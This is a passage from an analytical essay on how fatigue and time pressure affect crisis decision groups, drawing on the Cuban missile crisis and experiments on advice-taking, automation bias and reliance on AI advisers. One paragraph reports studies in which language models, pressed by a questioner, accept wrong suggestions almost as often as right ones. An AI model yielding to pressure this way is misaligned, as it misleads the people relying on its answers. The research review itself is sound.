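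Weizman's claim that Rabin could no longer make decisions has less support. The attendance list in Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee's *Protocol number 62* (1967) includes Rabin at a parliamentary committee meeting on 26 May. Notes published by the Wilson Center describe him updating the cabinet on an Egyptian reconnaissance flight while ministers waited to hear how Abba Eban's meeting with President Johnson had gone. The Times of Israel's article on a meeting two days before the war takes its headline, *A military and diplomatic noose is being cinched around us*, from Rabin's warning to the ministers. These accounts show that he was working, though he could still have made bad decisions.

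If Weizman was right about the orders, the army's commander did not check them for about a day and a half at a dangerous moment. These accounts include no example of an order that went wrong as a result.

### Collapse after defeat

George also lists leaders who broke down in other crises. British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse when the invasion of Suez failed in 1956. Stalin apparently became depressed for a time after Germany invaded in 1941. India's Jawaharlal Nehru and Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser were mentally and physically incapacitated after military setbacks in 1962 and 1967.

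These leaders collapsed after a disaster, so their cases are better evidence about the shock of failure than about long hours. Nor can we judge from Eden's collapse how well he was thinking when he chose to invade. He had been in poor health since a botched operation in 1953 and was taking stimulants, and either might have affected his judgement earlier. To show that, we would need to link his condition on a particular day to something he failed to check.

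It was close to midnight when Henry Kissinger and a few colleagues agreed on the American nuclear alert of 24–25 October 1973. How tired they were depended on how long each person had been awake and how they had slept during the previous two and a half weeks of war, so it can't be judged from the late hour alone.

### A week, day by day

Fatigue grew in October 1962 while other conditions also changed, so the table lists them side by side. It is based mainly on *Thirteen Days* and has that memoir's weaknesses. No witness reported the entries marked "inferred".

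| Day | Time and information | Fatigue | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (16 October) | Surprise; photographs that only experts can read | Inferred: most members are rested | Most prefer an air strike, but only in private |
| 2–3 | More missile sites found; some missiles could be ready within a week | Inferred: short nights start to add up | Members keep changing their minds |
| 4–6 | Members write and criticize rival plans; the president decides on day 5 | Impatience and anger on day 4 | Inferred: authors grow attached to their plans |
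| 7 | Congress, allies and the public learn of the missiles | Inferred: several nights of lost sleep | The president announces the quarantine |
| 11–12 | Two conflicting letters from Khrushchev; a U-2 lost; hours to reply | Some members are near exhaustion | Invasion forces are assembling; inferred: it is harder to change course |

Time pressure eased while the group deliberated in secret, but by day 12 the members again had only hours to decide. Information improved over the first few days, then became confusing when Khrushchev's letters contradicted each other.

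The fatigue column has the least support. It contains only two dated observations, both from one man, and the steady rise between them is a guess based on laboratory studies of short sleep. The real pattern may have been less steady. Robert Kennedy remembered feeling relaxed on the morning after the president's speech, though the feeling disappeared within minutes of the meeting's start. Members may have recovered some sleep around then, or may just have been relieved.

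Before the speech, the president could change course by persuading about a dozen colleagues. Afterwards he also had to consider allies, Congress and the public. He called the quarantine a first step, which left him free to do more. Doing less would still have been embarrassing.

If these changes matter as expected, a group should examine its options best between about the second and fifth days, when it has useful information, nobody has made public promises, and its members are tired but not exhausted. After that, they may check new reports mainly to see whether their policy is working, and stop asking whether it was right. This is a hypothesis that one crisis cannot confirm, and the timing would differ in other crises. Israel's leaders, for example, had no quiet days at the start of the October 1973 war.

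Even a detailed memory of events may not show whether fatigue affected a decision. On day 11, Khrushchev's long first letter arrived at about six in the evening. The group studied it late into the night, then left the analysis to the State Department and agreed to meet again in the morning. This may have been a sensible division of labour, or the members may have been too tired to continue.

### Why lapses in checking go unrecorded

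George pointed out that the breakdowns he listed were easy to see, which gave colleagues a chance to step in. Governments also have some protection against breakdowns, because several people and agencies share most important decisions, and officials tend to reduce a sick colleague's authority while leaving him in office. George thought few leaders break down under the stress of hard decisions. He worried more about the less visible harm that stress does to people who keep working.

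A breakdown leaves evidence because someone has to take over the work, call a doctor or explain an absence. It may also interest a political rival, as Rabin's did. An adviser who accepts a report without asking where it came from leaves no such evidence. Minutes usually record what people said, not the questions they didn't think to ask. The adviser may not remember accepting the report either, because nothing unusual happened.

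An adviser's lapse usually comes to light only if something goes wrong or someone happens to look. Four times in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence advised the president that the Soviet Union would not put offensive weapons in Cuba. Some agents had accurately reported missiles there, but their reports never reached him. Investigators found the reports later because photographs of the missiles had proved the advice wrong. Crisis fatigue did not cause this failure, but a lapse caused by fatigue would be just as hard to find.

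The president discovered another lapse by luck. On 23 October, the eighth day, he heard that the Soviets and Cubans had parked their aircraft wing tip to wing tip, which made them easy targets. He asked for photographs of American airfields in Florida to check whether his own air force had done the same, and it had. If he had not asked, the planes would probably have stayed where they were, the crisis would have ended peacefully, and no historian would have counted this as a failure of scrutiny.

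Researchers could look for lapses more systematically by counting how often members in the White House recordings asked how someone knew something, and comparing early meetings with late ones. A fall might mean that tired people were checking less, or that they had already settled most of the facts. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare how members questioned reports that were equally new and uncertain, and find out how much those members had slept.

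## Do tired or hurried people lean more on advice?

Minutes and memoirs rarely show an adviser accepting a report too readily, but experiments can, because the researchers supply the advice, know whether it is right and record what people do with it. In the experiments so far, people who had missed a night's sleep moved their own estimates further towards other people's, but they checked an automated aid more carefully than they did when rested. A deadline seems to have made pathologists rely slightly more on an AI system, but in another experiment a deadline did not make people follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often. These results differ partly because some of the people could check the advice and others could not.

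### Measuring the pull of advice

Suppose someone guesses that Paris and Amsterdam are 400 km apart by air. An adviser then says 500 km, and the person settles on 450. The final estimate has moved half of the way to the advice, so the *weight of advice* is 0.5:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate| = |450 − 400| ÷ |500 − 400| = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The true distance is 429 km, so in this case the advice reduced the error from 29 km to 21 km.

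A high weight is not necessarily a mistake. If an adviser is well-meaning and has formed an independent view, giving the advice about half the weight (0.5) is generally sensible, because two people's errors partly cancel out. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found most people give it less, about 0.3 on average. Someone who goes from 0.3 to 0.5 may therefore be using advice better.

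The weight also does not show whether anyone checked the advice. Two ministers could both move halfway towards an intelligence estimate, one after reading the reports behind it and the other because splitting the difference was easy. The formula above does not record the direction of a change either. A final estimate of 350 km would also score 0.5, although the person has moved away from the advice, so erratic second answers can look like reliance on advice.

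### A night awake and two human advisers

In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), Häusser, Leder and colleagues report what they call the first experiment on whether sleep loss affects how people use advice. They randomly assigned 96 students to a normal night's sleep or 24 hours awake. The sleepless students got up at eight in the morning, spent that night in the laboratory without caffeine, and started the test at eight the next morning. The others had slept for about six and a half hours.

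Each student estimated 30 distances between European cities. After every first estimate, the student saw a figure from one of two advisers and then gave a final estimate. The researchers presented the advisers as earlier participants and said that one had ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The stronger adviser's figures were wrong by 16 per cent on average and the weaker adviser's by 55 per cent. The students had no time limit and knew which adviser each figure came from.

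| Measure | Rested | Sleepless |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, both advisers | 34% | 43% |
| Weight given to the adviser ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Weight given to the adviser ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Average error of first estimates | 46% | 52% |
| Fall in error after the weaker adviser's figure | 8 points | 5 points |
| Fall in error after the stronger adviser's figure | 20 points | 27 points |

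Sleepless students gave advice more weight overall than rested students did. Most of the increase went to the weaker adviser, and the increase for the stronger one was small enough to be due to chance. Sleepless students could still tell the two advisers apart, but they gave the stronger one only about 1.6 times as much weight as the weaker, compared with about 2.1 times for rested students.

The tired students knew which adviser was which, since the screen told them every time. Häusser and colleagues suggest that they may have decided to rely more on other people in general. That made some sense, because the weaker adviser was almost as accurate as they were. Their own first estimates were also slightly worse than the rested students', although that difference might be due to chance.

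Giving more weight to advice helped the sleepless students when it came from the stronger adviser. They improved more than the rested students and finished with almost the same error, about 23 per cent. With the weaker adviser, the extra weight did not improve their accuracy any further, and they gained slightly less than the rested students, if anything. A tired minister may therefore lose very little with one excellent adviser, but is likely to take on more of the weaker advisers' errors when there are several of mixed quality.

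In a crisis, the minister has to judge each source by its past record, its access to the facts and how well its story fits other evidence. Sleepless people tend to avoid this kind of effort. The experiment made it unnecessary by attaching a rank to each report, so its result may understate how much sleep loss weakens people's ability to tell good sources from bad ones, but nobody has tested this.

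Häusser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why advice carried more weight with sleepless people. Sleepless people may have less confidence in their own judgement, or less of the self-control needed to resist influence. The researchers measured neither. Only under the first explanation could relying more on advice be good judgement, because people who know they are impaired have a reason to listen.

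Emotions can also make people take more advice or less. Häusser and colleagues cite an experiment by Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer in which anxious people took more advice, apparently because they thought less of themselves. In an earlier experiment by Gino and Schweitzer, people who were angry about something unrelated took less. An adviser who is both frightened and short of sleep might therefore be especially easy to persuade, unless he is also angry, as some of Kennedy's advisers were by the fourth day of the missile crisis.

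The researchers call the effect of sleep loss on advice-taking rather small. They expect it to be larger when an adviser is in the room and recommends a course of action, because ignoring someone to their face is more awkward than ignoring an estimate on a screen. Part of the measured effect could come from erratic second answers, which the formula counts as advice-taking. But erratic answers cannot explain all of it, because random changes would not have improved the sleepless students' accuracy so much when they had the stronger adviser.

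### A night awake and an automated aid

The students could not look up a distance, so they could only choose how much to believe an adviser. A further problem arises when people can check a machine's answer but don't. *Automation bias* means following an automated aid instead of searching and checking for oneself, including when the aid is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on something the machine got wrong.

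In an experiment published in 2011, psychologists in Berlin found that sleepless people made fewer of both kinds of error. One would expect them to make more, since checking takes effort and most of the sleepless students in Engle-Friedman and colleagues' experiment skipped even the instructions on a worksheet. The Berlin team asked 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, which supplied a cabin with oxygen and kept the pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When something broke, such as a valve, an alarm went off and an automated aid named the cause. The student could order the repair at once or first look at the readings that would confirm the diagnosis. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones each person had checked.

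Each student worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it got one wrong. Half the students received this wrong diagnosis during the day and half at night.

| Measure | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the necessary readings that students checked | 92% | 97% |
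| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had gradually become careless. They had checked fewer readings than the others throughout the session, and by the time the aid failed they looked at only about 62 per cent of the readings they needed. The students who caught the error by day had looked at all of them. Because the aid had been right for so long, some students had come to see checking as a waste of time, even though they were rested.

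While taking this extra care at night, students were slower at their other task, which was to click on an icon whenever it appeared to confirm that the radio link to the cabin was working. They also rated the work as more of an effort. Half the students had a more automated version of the aid, which carried out the repair itself once the student agreed. These students diagnosed faults as fast at night as by day while the aid was running, but when the researchers took it away for the last part of the session, they had much more trouble at night than by day. A group that has relied on a machine through the night could have similar trouble if the machine became unavailable at dawn.

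The comparison of seven students with one is less reliable than it looks, because each person met only one wrong diagnosis, always in the second session. Those who met it at night had first used the aid by day, while those who met it by day had first used it a week earlier, when they were exhausted. The students who fell for the wrong answer might have picked up a habit of relying on the aid during that first night. The figures on readings and time avoid this problem because they compare the same people by day and at night, in balanced order, but they show a much smaller change, from 92 to 97 per cent.

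A later experiment supports the extra checking but not the protection against error. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulator with 49 people, who worked at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon. The researchers did not keep anyone awake, so the experiment tested the effect of the body clock, not of lost sleep. The morning group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken to check a correct one, while the afternoon group checked both equally.

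The additional steps did not help the early group find the right answer. Across both groups, only 17 per cent of the repairs people ordered for the fault that the aid misdiagnosed were correct, compared with 89 per cent when the aid was right and 66 per cent for a later fault with no aid. A wrong diagnosis was apparently worse than none. Each participant also took a separate test, at the other time of day, that required watching several things at once. Participants noticed a red warning light 64 per cent of the time at five in the morning and 85 per cent of the time in the afternoon, but the gap appeared only when the main part of the test was difficult.

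### Why one group believed more and the other checked more

Both groups of sleep-deprived people may have been trying to guard against mistakes because they knew their own judgement was unreliable. In the distance task they could not check, so their best protection was to lean on someone else's estimate. Where the readings could give a definite answer in twenty seconds, it made sense to look at them. On this view, sleep loss makes people more cautious, and the task determines whether they rely on advice or check it.

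That explanation depends on people knowing that they are impaired. They can't miss it after a night awake, but after ten short nights, people in Van Dongen's experiment had almost stopped feeling sleepier even though their performance was still falling. Advisers in a long crisis are more likely to have had many short nights than one night awake, and might take no special care. The experiments on advice described here all used a single night of sleep loss.

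Training and warnings probably mattered too. The Berlin students had four hours of instruction and had to pass a test the next day in which they found faults on their own. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. Clegg and colleagues gave a similar warning, but only 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a short practice. A warning can prompt people to check more readings, but they also need enough training to understand them. This may be why the extra checks caught the error in Berlin and not in the later study, although the amount of sleep also differed.

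The third difference is how much else people had to do. The life-support system mostly ran by itself, and the Berlin psychologists suspected that students clicked on readings partly to stay awake. If so, checking would increase only where the work is slow enough to allow it. The students also treated diagnosis as their main job and neglected the radio link. An adviser on a crisis team has several jobs that each seem like the main one, and he may check the report on the opponent's fleet very carefully but neglect a cable from an ally.

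Most of the questions a crisis group must answer fall somewhere between estimating a flight distance and checking a valve. An adviser can look up the date of a cable or count the ships in a photograph, and one who has been warned and trained might do so even at four in the morning. Deciding whether the other government is bluffing takes judgment, because there is nowhere to look up the answer. The experiment on distances is the closer guide to such questions, and it suggests that a tired adviser will give a mediocre opinion more weight than it deserves.

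### Pathologists with ten seconds

Time pressure could make people rely more on a machine simply because reading an answer is quicker than working one out. Earlier findings are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which hurried people depended more on automation and another in which they depended on it less.

Their own experiment tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than fifteen years' experience. The participants looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells, a figure that laboratories need before some genetic tests. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI system. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit. The AI system was real, and its estimates were very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

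Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This measure gives the same result as the usual formula when the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice. It differs when people overshoot the advice or move away from it, and it can never exceed 1. Average reliance was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Similarly, in a separate statistical model, the AI's figure counted for less than the doctors' earlier estimate without the time limit, and for almost as much with it.

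The increase is small, and the design may have inflated it. The doctors had made their "first" estimate two weeks earlier and were now judging the image afresh. Estimates of tumour cells vary a great deal between experts, and probably from day to day for the same expert. A doctor who ignored the AI would still have given a somewhat different figure the second time, and the formula would count that as reliance. Hurried estimates presumably vary more, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could be noise. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI, which would have shown how much.

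The researchers measured automation bias by checking whether each estimate put the tissue on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of 560 judgements, about 7 per cent, a doctor had been right alone and was wrong after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. In another 29, correct advice led a doctor to correct a mistake. The harmful changes were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 each. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it, but with so few cases this is only weak evidence.

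Overall, the AI still helped, reducing the average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 when doctors had time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did not. More experienced doctors relied on it less, and so did those who had felt confident working alone. Ministers seldom have comparable experience with crisis decisions.

### A chatbot and a thirty-second limit

In the pathology experiment, the AI's figure was on the screen whether or not the doctor wanted it. In Shaw and Nave's (2026) preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot while solving problems that had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Without telling participants, the researchers made the chatbot answer some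 problems correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

In their second study, 228 people had 30 seconds for each problem and 257 had no time limit. Both groups opened the chatbot on about half of the problems. The first two rows of the table cover only those problems.

| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
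| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved a problem without access to the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users who answered correctly when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users who answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People followed wrong answers slightly less often with the time limit than without it. They also followed correct answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time before entering them, which the researchers counted as a mistake.

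Some accounts of the study nevertheless report that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", the preprint's term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They probably rely on a later analysis in which Shaw and Nave combined all three of their studies. It covers the problems on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People either followed the wrong answer, rejected it and found the right one, or rejected it and gave another wrong answer. Under time pressure, the odds of following the chatbot rather than rejecting it and finding the right answer were about three times as high.

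That ratio rose mainly because correct rejections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent. Failed rejections rose by about 8 points, to 14 per cent, so people followed the wrong answer only about 4 points more often. The direct comparison in the second study shows no rise. The estimate of "three times" is also very imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no change to a tenfold one.

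So the deadline did more to stop people from finding a better answer than to make them believe a bad one. These problems call for different remedies in a crisis group. If an official suspects, twenty minutes before a meeting, that a machine's assessment is wrong, a colleague who has already prepared another assessment will help him more than a reminder to be sceptical.

The high rates in both columns are more worrying than the difference between them. Even with unlimited time, people who consulted the chatbot followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers. In the first study, access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. But these were short puzzles with little at stake, and people chose whether to open the chatbot. Those who had access but rarely used it did about as well as people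 without access.

### Does it help when more is at stake?

Advisers might check a machine more carefully when a war could depend on it. Johnson (2026) tested a much milder version of this idea in *Raising the Stakes*. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 28 of the 40 pictures. For some, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy. Others read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and they could lose a £4.50 bonus.

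People in the second group took longer to decide when they had the AI's help, but they were no more accurate overall and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When their first answer was right and the AI disagreed, they typically kept it a third of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the low-stakes group, though this last difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

In Johnson's study, people in the low-stakes group who took longer were much more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Under high stakes, the time people took made practically no difference. Perhaps they used the extra time to doubt themselves, or wanted to share the responsibility with the machine. Johnson describes the high-stakes group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but that is a stronger claim than the estimates support. It is also unclear how different the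 stakes felt to people, because both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, close to the top of the scale.

Other experiments found that incentives do help. In the third of Shaw and Nave's studies, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for those who got neither payments nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

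*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people asked for AI advice less often when they had money at stake. In a further experiment, 853 participants could not choose whether to receive the advice. Having money at stake made them more likely to override it, and improved their accuracy only when AI advice was present. People with AI advice were also less willing to suspend judgement. Having money at stake made them more willing, but still less willing than people without AI. A group that ought to wait for another photograph might therefore reach premature closure because the AI has supplied an answer.

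Feedback may explain part of the disagreement over stakes. Shaw and Nave's participants found out after each problem whether trusting the chatbot had been a mistake, so they could learn when to doubt it. The same people also received the payments, so the study cannot show whether the feedback or the payments helped. Leaders in a crisis have a very strong incentive to be right but may wait weeks for feedback, and some of it never arrives.

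### The experiment that is missing

Searches of PubMed and a large preprint archive found no experiment in which sleep-deprived people received advice from a language model. The nearest evidence comes from the distance task, where the advice came from people, and the life-support task, where the aid gave short diagnoses of a few known faults. A language model, by contrast, can answer almost any question, give reasons and reply to objections. Those reasons could give a tired person something to check, or make checking seem unnecessary.

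People may also use advice from a language model differently from advice from a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. People judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three conditions. Decisions about giving depend largely on people's own values, so advice might have more effect on a question of fact. But the result is a reason not to treat people's high ratings of a chatbot as a measure of how much its advice influences them.

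## Would a machine that does not tire gain weight in a crisis group?

A machine could have more influence on a tired group even if no member trusted it more than before. The human advisers may contribute less, because their estimates get worse or they stop speaking. Listeners may discount advice less, and so move further towards the machine's answer. Or the group may act on that answer without anyone checking it.

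If the advisers have become less accurate, it is reasonable to rely more on a source that has not. Giving advice more weight can also help, since most people give it too little. But skipping the check does not make anyone more accurate, and it removes the step most likely to reveal that the machine is wrong.

### How much weight the machine deserves

Suppose a group needs to know how many hours an opponent's fleet will take to reach a strait. Four advisers and one machine each give an estimate. Assume that their errors are independent, that none of them tends to guess too high or too low, and that all are equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 20 hours. The variance, which is the square of that, is 400. The most accurate way to pool such estimates is to weight each source by the inverse of its variance:

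weight of a source = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ variance for all sources)

With equal variances, the four advisers and the machine each get one fifth of the weight. If ten short nights double the variance of the advisers' estimates while the machine's stays the same, each adviser should get half as much weight as the machine. The machine's share is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × ½), or one third.

The group has done nothing wrong so far, but the machine may have a hidden bias. For example, it may rely on old data about the fleet's engines, which makes its estimates 30 hours too long. This bias lengthens the pooled estimate by 6 hours if the machine's weight is one fifth, and by 10 hours if it is one third. The table compares the two weights once the advisers are tired. "Typical error" is the root mean square error, which counts both random error and bias.

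| Weight given to the machine | Typical error if the machine is unbiased | Typical error with a 30-hour bias |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 12.0 hours | 13.4 hours |
| One third | 11.5 hours | 15.3 hours |

Raising the machine's weight reduces the error by half an hour if the machine is sound and increases it by almost two hours if it has the bias. With these numbers, the higher weight helps only if the bias is below about 12 hours, which the group can't know unless somebody has checked.

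The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the advisers have read the same cables and sat in the same meetings. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the four estimates is only as accurate as averaging about 1.6 independent ones. A machine whose errors were unrelated to theirs should then get 38 per cent of the weight when the advisers were rested and 56 per cent when they were tired. The same bias would shift the result by about 12 hours in the first case and 17 hours in the second. But the machine has probably read many of the same reports. The more its errors overlap with the advisers', the less it adds, and changing the weights cannot remove an error that all five share.

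Advisers may also have seen the machine's answer before giving their own. Suppose each adviser moves 34 per cent of the way towards it before the meeting, as the rested students did in Häusser and colleagues' experiment. The chair then takes a simple average of the five estimates, still thinking that the machine's estimate has only a fifth of the weight. The bias shifts that average by 14 hours, or by 16 if the advisers move 43 per cent, as the sleepless students did.

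### Is the machine really steady?

The example assumes that the machine is as accurate on the tenth day as on the first. Software doesn't need sleep, but language models can lose accuracy during a conversation. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including sums, code and summaries of documents. Sometimes a model received the whole task in one message, and sometimes a simulated user revealed it piece by piece. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the information came in pieces.

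Scores on the models' best attempts fell much less, by 16 per cent. The larger change was a loss of consistency. When the task came in pieces, good and bad attempts at the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100, more than twice the gap when the model had everything at once. One cause was that models gave complete answers before they had all the information, then relied on their own wrong guesses. In a human group this would be called premature closure, but the models did it without fatigue. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those between.

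These results concern how information arrives, not how long a machine has been running. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message, the models scored about 95 per cent as well as on the original task. Restating everything at the end of a long conversation helped less. GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the whole task at once, 59 when it received the task in pieces, and 77 after a final restatement. Starting a new conversation with a full brief may therefore work better than correcting an old one, if the brief is well written.

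Newer models have the same weakness, though its size varies. People in a crisis often have to change their questions as well as add to them, as Kennedy's group did when Khrushchev's second letter set harder terms than the first. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who corrected earlier details or moved on to a related task. After six changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent. Its accuracy on software repairs fell less, from 86 to 80 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86 to 84.

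A crisis group would probably want a system that can search its files. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models with several methods of searching documents. When questions arrived in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7 per cent on average, and the search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points. Sometimes the conversational wording led the search to the wrong documents, and sometimes the search found the right ones but the model failed to combine them.

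Models can also give way to the person questioning them. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers one after another. Models that had at first declined to answer then accepted wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones. In a crisis group, an official could keep pressing a model until it agreed, then present its answer to colleagues as independent support. This would increase the official's weight in the group, although the model would appear to have gained it.

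The weakness may not last. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it arises because models misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra training recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the loss.

Length also matters when a group hands over a whole task. The research organization METR estimates AI systems' *time horizons*. A 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizons for 80 per cent success are far shorter. A group relying on the result would want much better than even odds, so the 50 per cent figure overstates how much it can safely delegate. A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. The system may finish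 it in minutes, so the figure does not mean that the system wears out after five hours.

### The people around the machine

Somebody has to write the questions, pass on the corrections and choose which parts of the answer go into a two-page summary, and these people get tired. If a staff officer forgets to mention that the fleet has changed course, the machine will give a fluent answer based on the old course. The ministers may then treat a tired person's mistake as the product of a source that never tires.

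There may also be fewer such people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets. An army corps using it needed twenty people to do about as well as a targeting cell that relied on more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. The paper also cites reports that US Central Command used the system extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, giving senior commanders in minutes what once took hours or days. A unit of twenty might rotate its staff sensibly, but it has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

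Supervising AI may itself be tiring. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Those whose work with AI required close oversight, such as reading and interpreting what a language model had written, reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

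The survey relied on what people said about themselves, and nobody tested their attention or counted their mistakes. It also can't show that the oversight caused the fatigue, because firms may give the most demanding AI work to people who are already overloaded. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), beSpacific's excerpt of the researchers' own account, reports that earlier studies disagree and that handing tiring tasks to AI sometimes relieves exhaustion. For a crisis staff, the effect probably depends on whether the machine replaces the night's reading or adds to it.

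### Why the machine might not gain weight

People sometimes reject a machine that is right, a tendency researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

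The largest experiment on such choices in a military setting suggests that they depend on people's knowledge of AI and their skill at the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each answer. Participants then saw a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in AI until they learn enough to recognise its limits.

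People who got every practice question right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every one wrong. People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. If exhaustion makes ministers doubt their judgement, they may behave more like the people who did badly in practice. But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants were also members of the public doing a job that the armed forces give to junior personnel.

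Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for group differences, the estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets were more willing to change their answers when the researchers described the source as well tested. Whether the source was a person or a machine made little difference to them.

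Training may explain the cadets' caution, but so may familiarity with chatbots, which had become familiar between the public's test in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure may be inflated, because the number of rounds counted is almost exactly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were included, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

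None of these participants had a superior in the room. In a cabinet, a machine's assessment has no rank, so its influence depends on who presents it. A minister may ignore an assessment from a junior analyst but accept the same one from the head of the armed forces. Secrecy can also reduce the machine's influence. During the first week of the Cuban missile crisis, only a small circle knew about the missiles, and a group that worried about leaks might withhold its most sensitive reports from a machine. The machine would then have less information than the advisers and deserve less weight. But secrecy also keeps out the specialists who could have checked the machine's assessment.

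Rivalry between agencies also limits a machine's influence. The foreign ministry is unlikely to defer to the defence ministry's system, and may produce an assessment from its own. In a 1997 thesis, Russ Berkoff, an American army major, expected officials to use AI for political ends, and argued that spreading it throughout the decision-making system would prevent any one side from gaining an advantage (*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*).

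### When several machines agree

If every agency brings its own AI system, the group has advice from several to weigh. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 people who made predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a person would want a second date. Each AI was right in 70 per cent of cases. On the income and dating questions, people were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement.

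Agreement among the AIs had a large effect. The table covers people who saw three AIs.

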